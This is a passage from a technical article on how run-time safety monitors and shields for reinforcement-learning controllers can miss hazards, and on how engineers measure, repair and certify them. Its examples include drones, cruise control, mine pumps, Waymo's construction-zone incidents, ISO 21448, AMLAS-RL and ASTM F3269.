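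The proof of this result assumes that the detector's position errors stay below a known limit and that the engineers have a correct model of how things move. It also covers only the objects the engineers chose to detect. If a drone's detector detects only walls and people, the monitor never receives the position of a washing line strung across an alley, so it can't check for a collision with it. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems. That is plausible in a warehouse where staff control what comes in, but much less plausible in a street.

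A model can also include the right quantities but wrongly rule out an event. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because pumping could set off an explosion. For simplicity, the model assumes high water and methane never occur together. If they do, one rule requires pumping and the other forbids it, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

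Finally, a monitor's model can become wrong when the system is damaged. If a chipped propeller halves the drone's braking, a monitor that still uses the old stopping distance will intervene too late.

### Why new probabilities cannot restore a missing transition

On the drone's grid, the shield allows a move north from 3C because the drone can end up only in 3D or 4D, and it can still avoid the building from both. Now suppose a rare, strong gust can carry the drone two columns east, into the wall at 5D, but the designers did not list this outcome.

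Since both listed cells carry no risk, a shield that uses probabilities calculates:

risk of flying north = P(3D) × 0 + P(4D) × 0 = 0

The answer is zero whatever the two probabilities are. An interval around each probability makes no difference, because even the highest value in the interval is multiplied by zero.

More data does not help either. If 10 of 1,000 moves end at 5D, the program has nowhere to record them. Whether it discards them or counts them as arrivals in 4D, the nearest listed cell, it still calculates a risk of zero, although 1 per cent of the moves hit the wall. Bayesian updating has the same limitation, because it multiplies each outcome's prior probability by a measure of how well that outcome fits the evidence, and a prior of zero stays at zero. A person or a program has to add the missing transition to the model.

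A cautious designer could add a catch-all outcome, "anything else", and treat it as a crash. After 1,000 moves without a surprise, a standard 95 per cent bound puts the probability of this outcome at 0.3 per cent per move at most. Over a flight of 100 moves, 0.3 per cent per move amounts to a 26 per cent chance of a crash. A shield with a limit of 5 per cent per flight would therefore reject every action, and a worst-case shield would block takeoff.

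### Hidden unsafe states and the safety estimator

Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Safety Constraints*, study monitors whose constraints miss hazards. They use the term "hidden unsafe state" for an unsafe state that the constraints classify as safe. They attribute such errors to unexpected changes in the environment or in the machine, such as damage.

Their example is an inverted pendulum, a bar that a controller tries to keep upright. The bar is 1 metre long and has a mass of 2 kilograms. The controller can push it horizontally to the left or right with a force of 2 newtons. The state consists of the bar's angle from upright and its angular velocity.

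A force of 2 newtons is weak compared with the bar's weight. If the bar pivots at its lower end and the force acts at the top, the controller can bring a motionless bar back only while

F × d × cos θ > m × g × (d/2) × sin θ

where F is the force, d the length, m the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and θ the angle. This works out as an angle of less than 11.5 degrees. Speed matters too. If the bar swings through the upright position at more than about 45 degrees per second, the controller cannot stop it before it passes the point of no return.

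Suppose a monitor treats every angle below 20 degrees as safe. A motionless bar at 15 degrees is in a hidden unsafe state, because it has not broken the constraint but is certain to fall. An engineer could lower the limit to 11.5 degrees, which would be correct for a motionless bar. But if a fault later halved the force, the true limit would drop to 5.8 degrees, and angles between 5.8 and 11.5 degrees would become hidden unsafe states.

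Ro and colleagues add a second learning component, the safety estimator, alongside the controller. It learns from the monitor's output to estimate which other states are unsafe, then produces an action mask to keep the controller out of them. This is possible because even an imperfect monitor detects some violations, such as a bar that has already fallen too far, and the states leading up to them provide evidence about what the monitor missed. One version of the method stores safe and unsafe states in separate memories for training the estimator.

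They also changed the Bellman equation, which many reinforcement learning algorithms use to update their estimates. In its ordinary form for choosing the best action, it is

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The long-run value of action a in state s is the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′. A mask may forbid that best action. Suppose pushing right in s′ is worth 50 points but masked, and pushing left is worth 20. The ordinary equation then bases the earlier action's value on 50 points that the controller can't collect. A common solution is to take the maximum over the permitted actions only, which gives the correct figure of 20.

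In the pendulum simulation, the method reduced safety violations by 37 per cent. The controller also learned faster, which Ro and colleagues attribute to fewer violations early in training.

For every 100 violations without the estimator, 63 would still occur with it. Some of these are unavoidable with this approach, because the estimator needs examples of danger before it can recognise danger. The result comes from a single simulated machine with two state variables and two possible actions, so it provides little evidence about drones or cars.

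Ro and colleagues have not settled how to ensure that the estimator's set of unsafe states includes every state that is really unsafe (an over-approximation). If the set misses any, the mask can still allow a fatal action. They were also still working on how to use what the estimator has learned to correct the monitor itself.

### Checking whether the model still fits

The safety estimator learns from violations. A monitor can sometimes detect a problem before any violation occurs, because the machine has stopped moving as the model predicts. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), derive two monitors from a computer-checked safety proof:

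- The **controller monitor** receives the current state and a proposed action, and checks whether the action is one that the proof covers.
- The **model monitor** receives the previous state, the action taken and the new state, and checks whether the model's equations could have produced this change.

The car should slow down by 8 metres per second every second when it brakes fully. After a tenth of a second of full braking from 20 metres per second, the model predicts a speed of 19.2. If the measured speed is 19.6, the car is braking only half as hard as it should, and the model monitor reports a mismatch.

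As long as the model fits, the agent may choose any action the controller monitor approves. Fulton and Platzer prove that every state the agent reaches is then safe, provided the model is accurate and the agent can observe the whole state. When the model monitor reports a mismatch, the agent may take any action, since the proof no longer justifies the restrictions. In a variant, the agent instead earns a reward for returning to conditions the model describes.

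Lifting the restrictions makes sense if the wrong model is blocking the only action that would avoid harm. In other cases the restrictions are still useful. On a wet road, for example, full braking may remain the car's best option even though the proof no longer guarantees that it will stop in time.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on simulated cruise control, where a car has to follow another without hitting it or losing it. They trained agents with and without the monitors, then ran each finished policy from 12,848 starting states. In half of the tests, they introduced an error that the model did not include, a 5 per cent chance that the gap between the cars would suddenly change by 2 units. These are the results after 100,000 training steps:

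| Environment | Monitors | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | Yes | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | No | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Sudden changes in the gap | Yes | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Sudden changes in the gap | No | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented nearly all crashes, even when the model was slightly wrong. However, the car with monitors lost the car in front from 96 per cent of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that this happened less often than without monitors, but by their figures it happened more than five times as often. The car with monitors was also more likely to follow steadily, though neither car did this well.

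Larger errors caused more crashes. When the chance of a sudden change rose to 50 per cent, the original method crashed from 41 starting states, and the variant that rewards a return to modelled conditions crashed from 34.

A model monitor can detect a mismatch only after it has happened, which may be too late. Suppose the car starts braking 25 metres from the lorry, and the road turns out to be wet. A tenth of a second later the monitor can detect the mismatch, but the car has 23 metres left and needs 48 to stop. If the car had braked lightly a minute earlier, the monitor could have detected the wet road in time.

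The model monitor also checks only the quantities in the model. If the model describes the car's speed and the gap to the lorry but leaves out pedestrians, the monitor won't raise an alarm when a child runs into the road, because the car is still moving as predicted.

### Leaving a term open and estimating it on the move

Engineers who can foresee which quantity might be wrong can leave it as an unknown in the model. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* describes shields that estimate such unknowns while the machine runs. One example is a train that must stop before a given point. Its actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the acceleration the controller commands, θ is how strongly the train responds, and φ is a constant error. The shield starts with bounds on θ and φ, but not their exact values.

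The engineers prove in advance that the train is safe for any values within the limits, as long as the shield assumes the weakest possible braking. If B is the strongest braking that the controller can command and v is the speed, the assumed stopping distance is

v² / (2 × (lowest θ × B − highest φ))

At 20 metres per second, with B = 8 and φ = 0, the car's stopping distance is 50 metres if the lowest possible θ is 0.5. If measurements show that θ is at least 0.9, the distance falls to 28 metres. The shield can then let the car drive faster near the stopping point, and the engineers do not have to repeat the proof.

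Measurements contain noise, so each new limit has a small chance of being wrong. The designer sets a maximum for the total chance of error, such as one in a million, and every update uses up part of it. Once it is used up, the shield keeps its existing limits. The program that chooses which measurements to combine must choose them without using their values. Otherwise it could keep only the readings that make the brakes look strong.

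The method had no crashes in any of its simulated tests, during training or afterwards. The table compares it with an unshielded agent and with a shield that never updates its limits, which also had no crashes:

| Task | Crashes in training without a shield | Score without a shield | Score with updated limits | Score with fixed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train going up and down a hill | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
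| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Updating the limits recovered much of the performance that is lost under a cautious fixed shield. The robot looking for a bridge could not learn its task with fixed limits, because the shield could not account for the bridge once the robot found it. With updates, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

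These results depend on whether the engineers left the right terms open. Once the correct values are filled in, the proof requires the model to allow every transition that can really occur. A train whose brakes fade as they heat up does not fit the formula θu + φ with constant θ and φ, however many measurements the shield takes.

Damage during a journey is a problem for the same reason. Suppose measurements have shown that θ is at least 0.9, and a fault then reduces it to 0.5. The shield still uses a stopping distance of 28 metres when the true one is 50. Engineers could allow for this by letting θ change over time, but they would have to think of it beforehand and specify a maximum rate of change. For tracks with varying slopes, the framework similarly requires engineers to supply the maximum rate at which the slope's effect can change along the track.

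### Repairing an assumption that has failed

For a machine with a small number of discrete conditions, a program can change the structure of the model itself. Georgescu and colleagues do this with a component that compares what happens with the assumptions behind the shield. When an event contradicts an assumption, the system pauses the agent and starts a repair:

1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow the event.
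2. A second program checks whether a controller can still meet every requirement.
3. If not, the second program produces a counterexample, and the learning program uses it to weaken the requirements as well.
4. The second program computes a new shield from the repaired rules.

In the mine, this procedure removes the conflict by changing the rule so that the pump must run when the water is high unless there is methane. Changing the probabilities could not have added this missing case.

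The check in step 2 can also expose assumptions that the designers had not noticed. Georgescu and colleagues wanted the pump to always clear high water eventually. The check showed that no controller could guarantee this, because methane might stay forever. They had to add the assumption that the mine would repeatedly be free of methane for at least two steps at a time.

They trained agents in a simulated mine where the original assumption held, then tested them in one where it did not. They ran a similar test on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. In the test version, oxygen started to run out twice as fast once it fell to a certain level. Success means meeting the repaired requirements:

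| Shield | Mine: success / reward | Seaquest: success / reward |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the original assumptions | 0% / −747 | 0% / 0 |
| Repaired during operation | 100% / −765 | 100% / 59 |

In the mine, the repair reduced reward only slightly. In Seaquest, the agent earned 76 with a shield built in advance from the correct oxygen rule, so starting with the right model was still better on average, although scores varied widely between runs.

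When the mine has both methane and high water, the repaired shield keeps the pump off and lets the water rise, and this is defined as success. Preventing an explosion may well be the right priority, but the repair procedure searches for the smallest logical change without comparing the harm from a flood with the harm from an explosion. The repaired rules are at least readable, so an engineer can review them.

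A repair also takes time, and Georgescu and colleagues warn that it can become slow for large sets of rules. A pump may be able to wait for a new shield, but a drone in flight needs a safe fallback in the meantime. The method also needs a finite list of discrete conditions and can only detect violations of assumptions about those conditions. If the mine fills with carbon monoxide and the model has no variable for it, nothing triggers a repair.

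### Learning the requirement from labelled runs

None of these methods would keep the drone away from the school playground, because the monitor has no rule against flying there. The drone moves as the model predicts, and no written assumption fails.

People can often recognise an unsafe flight even if they did not think of the rule beforehand. *TraCeS* (Low and Kumar, 2025) uses such judgements to learn an unknown definition of safety from complete runs that someone has labelled safe or unsafe. The earlier learned monitors predict violations of a known rule.

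A label for a whole run does not show which step was at fault. In the 2026 version of *TraCeS*, a model gives each step a score, and the product of the scores so far is the estimated probability that the run has not yet broken the rule. Suppose four steps have scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.40 and 0.97. The estimated probability falls from 97 per cent after two steps to 39 per cent after three, so the model attributes the violation mainly to the third step. Training adjusts the scores to match the labels of many runs.

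Constrained reinforcement learning then uses the learned scores, so they influence what the policy learns but do not check each action at run time. Günster and colleagues instead add learned constraints to ATACOM, an existing method for safe exploration. They report safer behaviour during training than leading alternatives and equal or better final performance. Other researchers infer constraints from expert demonstrations or from the moments when a human supervisor stops the agent.

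All of this depends on the people who supply the examples. If none of 1,000 labelled flights crosses a playground, the program has no evidence about playgrounds. If some do, but the labellers mark every flight without a crash as safe, the program will learn that flying over children is acceptable. The labellers therefore have to recognise the danger, even though they don't have to write the rule.

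### Unknown scenarios and the operating domain

ISO 21448, a car industry standard published in 2022, addresses this problem. It covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the system's design or performance is inadequate for the situation. For example, a camera system may work as designed but fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems.

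ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four groups:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Engineers improve the system or restrict its use, then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Engineers confirm that the system behaves safely |
| **Unknown** | Engineers search for these scenarios so that they can deal with them | These cause no harm, but engineers may discover them during the search |

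Nobody can list the unknown hazardous scenarios, so the standard requires developers to look for them and to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but not to prove that no unknown hazard remains. They can analyse the weaknesses of each sensor, simulate unusual combinations of events and drive long distances on real roads. The search continues after the car goes on sale, because new kinds of vehicle or road layout can create hazards that did not exist during development.

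Developers can also restrict the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is supposed to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. If a driverless shuttle cannot reliably detect ice, its operator can keep it in the garage whenever the temperature is below 3 degrees Celsius. This also protects passengers from cold-weather hazards that nobody has identified yet.

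A restriction works only if someone or something recognises when the vehicle is about to leave its domain. The shuttle's operator can check a thermometer, but may not know that a road that was open yesterday is full of construction workers tonight.

Waymo's driverless taxis had trouble with closures of this kind in 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the cars drove into freeway construction zones in six cases in the Phoenix area in April, and that seven cars drove between lane-closure cones near San Francisco on 18 May. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. According to the recall report, the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

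Waymo paused its freeway service and began to restore it in late July. On 5 November, three cars entered another closure, on Route 101 near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles told KQED that they did so despite the earlier corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The department barred the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide. Both steps restrict the operating domain. The news reports do not say that reinforcement learning controlled the cars or that a separate safety monitor failed, so the incidents are not evidence of a failed reinforcement learning monitor.

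Waymo says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The company also reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles up to June (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). That figure is compatible with repeated mistakes at closures, because entering a construction zone without hitting anyone does not count as an injury crash. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions.

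## How can anyone tell how much a monitor misses?

A fleet's accident rate does not reveal how often its monitor misses, because a good policy may rarely propose anything unsafe. To measure misses, engineers have to find the hazardous encounters, the occasions when the machine would have come to harm without a monitor, and check what the monitor did in each. They also need other figures alongside the miss rate, since any single figure can improve while the system gets worse:

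| Measure | What it counts | How it can improve for a bad reason |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Hazardous encounters that the monitor passes as safe | The monitor intervenes nearly all the time |
| False-alarm rate | Safe encounters in which the monitor intervenes | The monitor hardly ever intervenes |
| Warning time | Average time between an alarm and the violation it predicts | The monitor misses hazards that appear late, so they drop out of the average |
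| Intervention rate | Share of operating time with the fallback in control | The monitor misses more |
| Fallback success | Interventions that end safely | More interventions happen when there was no danger |
| Task completion | Deliveries made | Someone switches the monitor off |

Suppose the delivery drone makes 10,000 flights, of which 100 would end in a crash without a monitor. The fallback is an emergency landing. It works in 80 per cent of real emergencies and every time there was no danger, but it always ends the delivery. The same monitor might perform like this at two alarm thresholds:

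| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous flights detected | 90 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| False alarms | 100 | 2,000 |
| Interventions that end safely | 172 of 190 (91%) | 2,076 of 2,095 (99%) |
| Crashes | 28 | 24 |
| Deliveries | 9,800 | 7,900 |

The fallback success rate rises to 99 per cent, even though landings in an emergency are no more likely to succeed. Halving the miss rate prevents only four crashes, because most of the remaining crashes are failed landings, and it results in 1,900 fewer deliveries.

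Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that put safety and usefulness side by side. They wrote them for monitors of perception software, but the definitions also fit the drone:

- safety gain = average safety with the monitor − average safety without it
- residual hazard = average safety of a flawless system − average safety with the monitor
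- availability cost = average mission reward without the monitor − average mission reward with it

If a flight scores 1 for safety when it does not crash and 1 for the mission when it delivers, the high threshold has a safety gain of 0.0072, a residual hazard of 0.0028 and an availability cost of 0.01. The low threshold has a safety gain of 0.0076, a residual hazard of 0.0024 and an availability cost of 0.20. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system, here 0.01, so a large safety gain may only mean the policy was poor. The gain can be negative if interventions do more harm than they prevent. Guerin and colleagues stress that the scores hold only for the particular model and operating conditions. A team that retrains its policy has to measure them again.

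After an intervention, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Once the drone has landed, for example, nobody can tell from its log whether it would have crashed. Events on a real street can't be rerun to find out, but simulated ones can. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes how researchers run the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the accidents it prevented and the interventions that were unnecessary.

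### What a perfect record proves

Suppose a monitor misses each hazardous encounter with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the miss rate were above the limit, a perfect record would occur less than one time in twenty.

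SMARLA's 99 correct predictions out of 99 on the Cart-Pole task are compatible with a miss rate of 3 per cent. Engineers need about 3,000 encounters without a miss to show that a monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000. If one miss occurs, they need about 4,700 encounters in total.

Hazardous encounters may be rare. If one occurs every 10,000 hours, observing 3,000 of them takes 30 million hours, or nearly three and a half years for 1,000 vehicles running day and night.

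The encounters must also be independent. A team that tests braking for the same lorry 3,000 times on a dry track learns very little about wet roads, where the monitor might fail every time.

### Why most alarms can be false

The rarity of hazards also affects the share of alarms that are false. In SMARLA's highway test, 59 of 1,000 runs were hazardous. SMARLA detected 40 of them and gave false alarms in 4.9 per cent of the safe runs, so nearly half of its alarms were correct.

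Now suppose the same monitor works on a safer road, where only 59 runs in 100,000 are hazardous, and that neither its detection rate nor its false-alarm rate changes. It still detects 40 of the 59. But 4.9 per cent of the 99,941 safe runs is about 4,900 false alarms:

share of alarms that are right = 40 / (40 + 4,900) = 0.8 per cent

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is right. For half the alarms to be right, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.04 per cent without losing any detections.

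How much this matters depends on what an alarm does. Slightly correcting the steering 4,900 times may bother nobody, but 4,900 emergency stops could themselves cause accidents. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) that TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system in today's airliners, often gives false alerts that add to pilots' workload. Hobbs and colleagues accordingly suggest measuring how strongly a monitor changes the commands as well as how long it is in control.

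### Simulation and the search for failures

A simulator can start each run moments before the hazard. If a run takes one minute, 3,000 encounters take 50 hours of simulated time instead of 30 million hours on the road.

A miss rate measured in simulation applies only to the simulated world. Suppose a monitor misses nothing in 3,000 simulated encounters, but the simulator leaves out glare from a low sun. If 2 per cent of real encounters happen in such glare and the monitor misses half of those, its real miss rate is at least 1 per cent, ten times the 0.1 per cent limit that the simulation seemed to establish. Another million runs of the same simulator would not correct this error.

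Engineers can also make rare events more common on purpose and correct for it afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a dangerous gust hits one flight in 10,000. If the simulator raises this to one in ten, 10,000 flights will contain about 1,000 gusts instead of one. Each gust now counts for a thousandth of a real one. If the monitor misses 50, the estimate is

50 × 0.001 / 10,000 = 5 missed gusts per million flights

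This works only if the engineers know how often the gust really occurs. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low.

Other searches look for failures without estimating how often they occur. Skurka and colleagues found the underrated cases in their artificial task this way, by generating random runs and discarding those without risk until they had 100 risky ones. A team can repair the misses it finds, but it cannot calculate a miss rate from their number, and if it finds none, it may have searched in the wrong places.

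Engineers can occasionally test a neural network on every entry in the table it replaces. Christensen and colleagues compress a large table of collision-avoidance advice for aircraft into a network, compare the network with every entry, and store its mistakes in a small second table, which the software checks first. The combined system matches the original table at every grid point. However, the comparison does not cover positions between grid points and cannot reveal errors in the original table. The horizontal version of the problem also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second.

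### When controller and monitor fail together

It is tempting to multiply failure rates. If the policy proposes an unsafe action in one encounter in 10,000 and the monitor misses one unsafe action in 1,000, the product is one accident in 10 million encounters. The correct formula is

P(accident) = P(policy errs) × P(monitor misses, given that the policy errs)

assuming that the fallback always works. The second factor equals the monitor's ordinary miss rate only if the two fail independently.

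Suppose the policy and the monitor rely on the same camera, and low sun blinds it in one encounter in 100,000. The policy drives on and the monitor detects no obstacle. This alone causes one accident in 100,000 encounters, 100 times the rate found by multiplying their separate error rates. These encounters account for only a tenth of the policy's errors, but the monitor misses every one. The monitor therefore misses about 10 per cent of the policy's errors, not 0.1 per cent. A test that feeds the monitor randomly chosen unsafe actions in good light would not reveal this.

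Glare that blinds one camera would also blind a second camera of the same model. Radar would help more because glare does not affect it, although heavy rain might degrade both radar and cameras. Independence is especially hard to achieve when the task depends on vision. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study software that finds the runway in a camera image during landing in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They observe that conventional monitors can check a system against redundant measurements, but complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks.

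One recommendation for a network that detects runways in camera images is to combine three kinds of monitor. The first checks whether conditions such as position and weather are within the range the system was designed for. The second looks for images unlike the training data, and the third looks for signs that the network is failing on the current image. The first can use instruments other than the camera, but the other two depend on the same image as the runway detector, so a camera fault that produces a plausible picture could mislead them too.

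Bad data can also make the monitor dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a failed navigation sensor must not cause the F-16's ground-avoidance system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore required that it not start a recovery while a subsystem it depends on has failed. This rule prevents the wrong manoeuvre but leaves the pilot unprotected until the fault clears, so a fair estimate of the miss rate must include the time the monitor is unavailable.

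### Hazards that are missing from the tests

People usually write a monitor's tests from the same list of hazards they used to design it. If nobody thought of the danger of flying a drone over a playground, the tests will label every such flight as safe and count the monitor as correct each time it allows one. The monitor can then finish testing with no recorded misses and still allow these flights every day.

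Records from real operation can give some idea of how much is missing. Suppose engineers sort 1,000 randomly chosen hazardous encounters by type, and five are the only one of their type. They can then use a standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, to predict that about 5 in 1,000 future hazardous encounters will be of a type not yet seen. The road testing that ISO 21448 calls for could supply such records. But the estimate does not measure how harmful the new types will be, and it counts only encounters that someone recognised as hazardous, which would exclude the playground flights.

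### Assurance cases and AMLAS-RL

Since testing leaves doubt, developers of dangerous machines often present their evidence in an assurance case. This is a structured argument that links a claim, such as "the drone is acceptably safe to fly over this town", to the evidence and assumptions behind it. A reviewer can then challenge each link.

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, describe a method called AMLAS-RL for building such a case for a learned controller. It adapts AMLAS, an earlier method for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. Each of the six stages produces evidence and an argument based on it:

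| Stage | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the controller, based on the system and its surroundings |
| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in a form that the learning engineers can use |
| 3. Data management | Plans for training, internal tests and independent verification |
| 4. Model learning | The trained policy, a log of design decisions and the internal test results |
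| 5. Model verification | Results from a separate team, whose plan the developers have not seen |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the whole system and a log of erroneous behaviour |

If the evidence at any stage falls short, the developers return to an earlier one.

The worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones. It passed the developers' test of 1,000 random trials. The verification team then ran 500 more random trials and 250 that began 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. The team also built and mathematically analysed a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle.

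| | Requirement | Developers' tests | Random verification | Starting near the obstacle | Probabilistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle failed two of the three requirements near the obstacle, and Imrie and colleagues advise going back to stage 3. This is a good argument for a separate team with its own plan, because 1,500 random trials had shown no sign of a problem.

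The figures don't fully justify the pass and fail marks. With 1,000 trials, a success rate of 60.2 per cent has a margin of error of about ±3 percentage points, so the true rate could well be below 60. The margin on the 57.6 per cent is about ±6 points, so the true rate near the obstacle could be above 60. The vehicle is also required to spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the tests report averages, and the average could be 16 even if many missions exceeded 20.

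The probabilities in the probabilistic model come from 5,000 runs of the same simulator, so the model isn't independent evidence either. Imrie and colleagues assume that this simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, and leave tests on a physical robot to future work. They also assume that the requirements for the whole system are correct, and leave the evidence for them to the wider safety case. If those requirements omit a hazard, all six stages of the method can succeed without anyone noticing the omission.

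The example vehicle has no monitor. Imrie and colleagues mention a post-shield as a possible remedy if the stage 6 log shows dangerous actions. A team that added one could include its miss and false-alarm rates in the evidence for stages 5 and 6, but the paper gives no such figures.

### The aviation standard for run-time assurance

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) deals directly with monitors. ASTM wrote it mainly for drones running software that has not gone through the usual aviation checks, such as learned controllers. ASTM's 2026 volume still lists this edition.

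Its central idea is coverage. The designer works out the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, and the set in which at least one fallback can keep the aircraft safe. Coverage is the overlap:

coverage = monitor coverage ∩ fallback coverage

Suppose the drone's monitor can detect obstacles in any wind, but its fallback, hovering, works only in winds of up to 10 metres per second. In stronger winds the monitor can detect danger but not prevent it, so those conditions lie outside the coverage. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain in *ASTM F3269* that a designer must close such a gap with a new monitor or fallback, or forbid the aircraft to operate in those conditions.

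The standard also requires designers to

- measure every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery;
- set a threshold that leaves the fallback enough time to keep the aircraft within its safe limits;
- check incoming data for impossible values and for consistency with other measurements;
- detect and handle failures of the monitor, the switch and the fallback.

These requirements address several ways a monitor can miss. For instance, the consistency checks can expose a faulty speed sensor if the distance to a wall shrinks faster than the reported speed allows.

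The ASTM standard sets no numerical limit on misses. It treats any departure from the safe limits as a failure of the run-time assurance system, and how rigorous the evidence must be depends on a separate assessment of how much harm a failure could do. For false alarms, the standard only recommends that the designer define an acceptable rate in the specification of the larger system.

A designer can follow every requirement and still be wrong about coverage, because the calculation depends on what the designer knows about the aircraft and its surroundings. If the model leaves out ice on the propellers, the calculated coverage may include freezing weather in which the fallback doesn't work. The standard also doesn't cover hardware and software integration, and it includes a disclaimer that it does not address every safety concern.

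According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor and fallback need the same level of assurance as the function they protect. Aviation grades these levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have reconciled machine learning with conventional aviation methods up to level C, in selected applications, and that higher levels need new methods. A learned monitor that guards a level A function would therefore need stronger evidence than conventional methods can provide, however few misses it had in testing.
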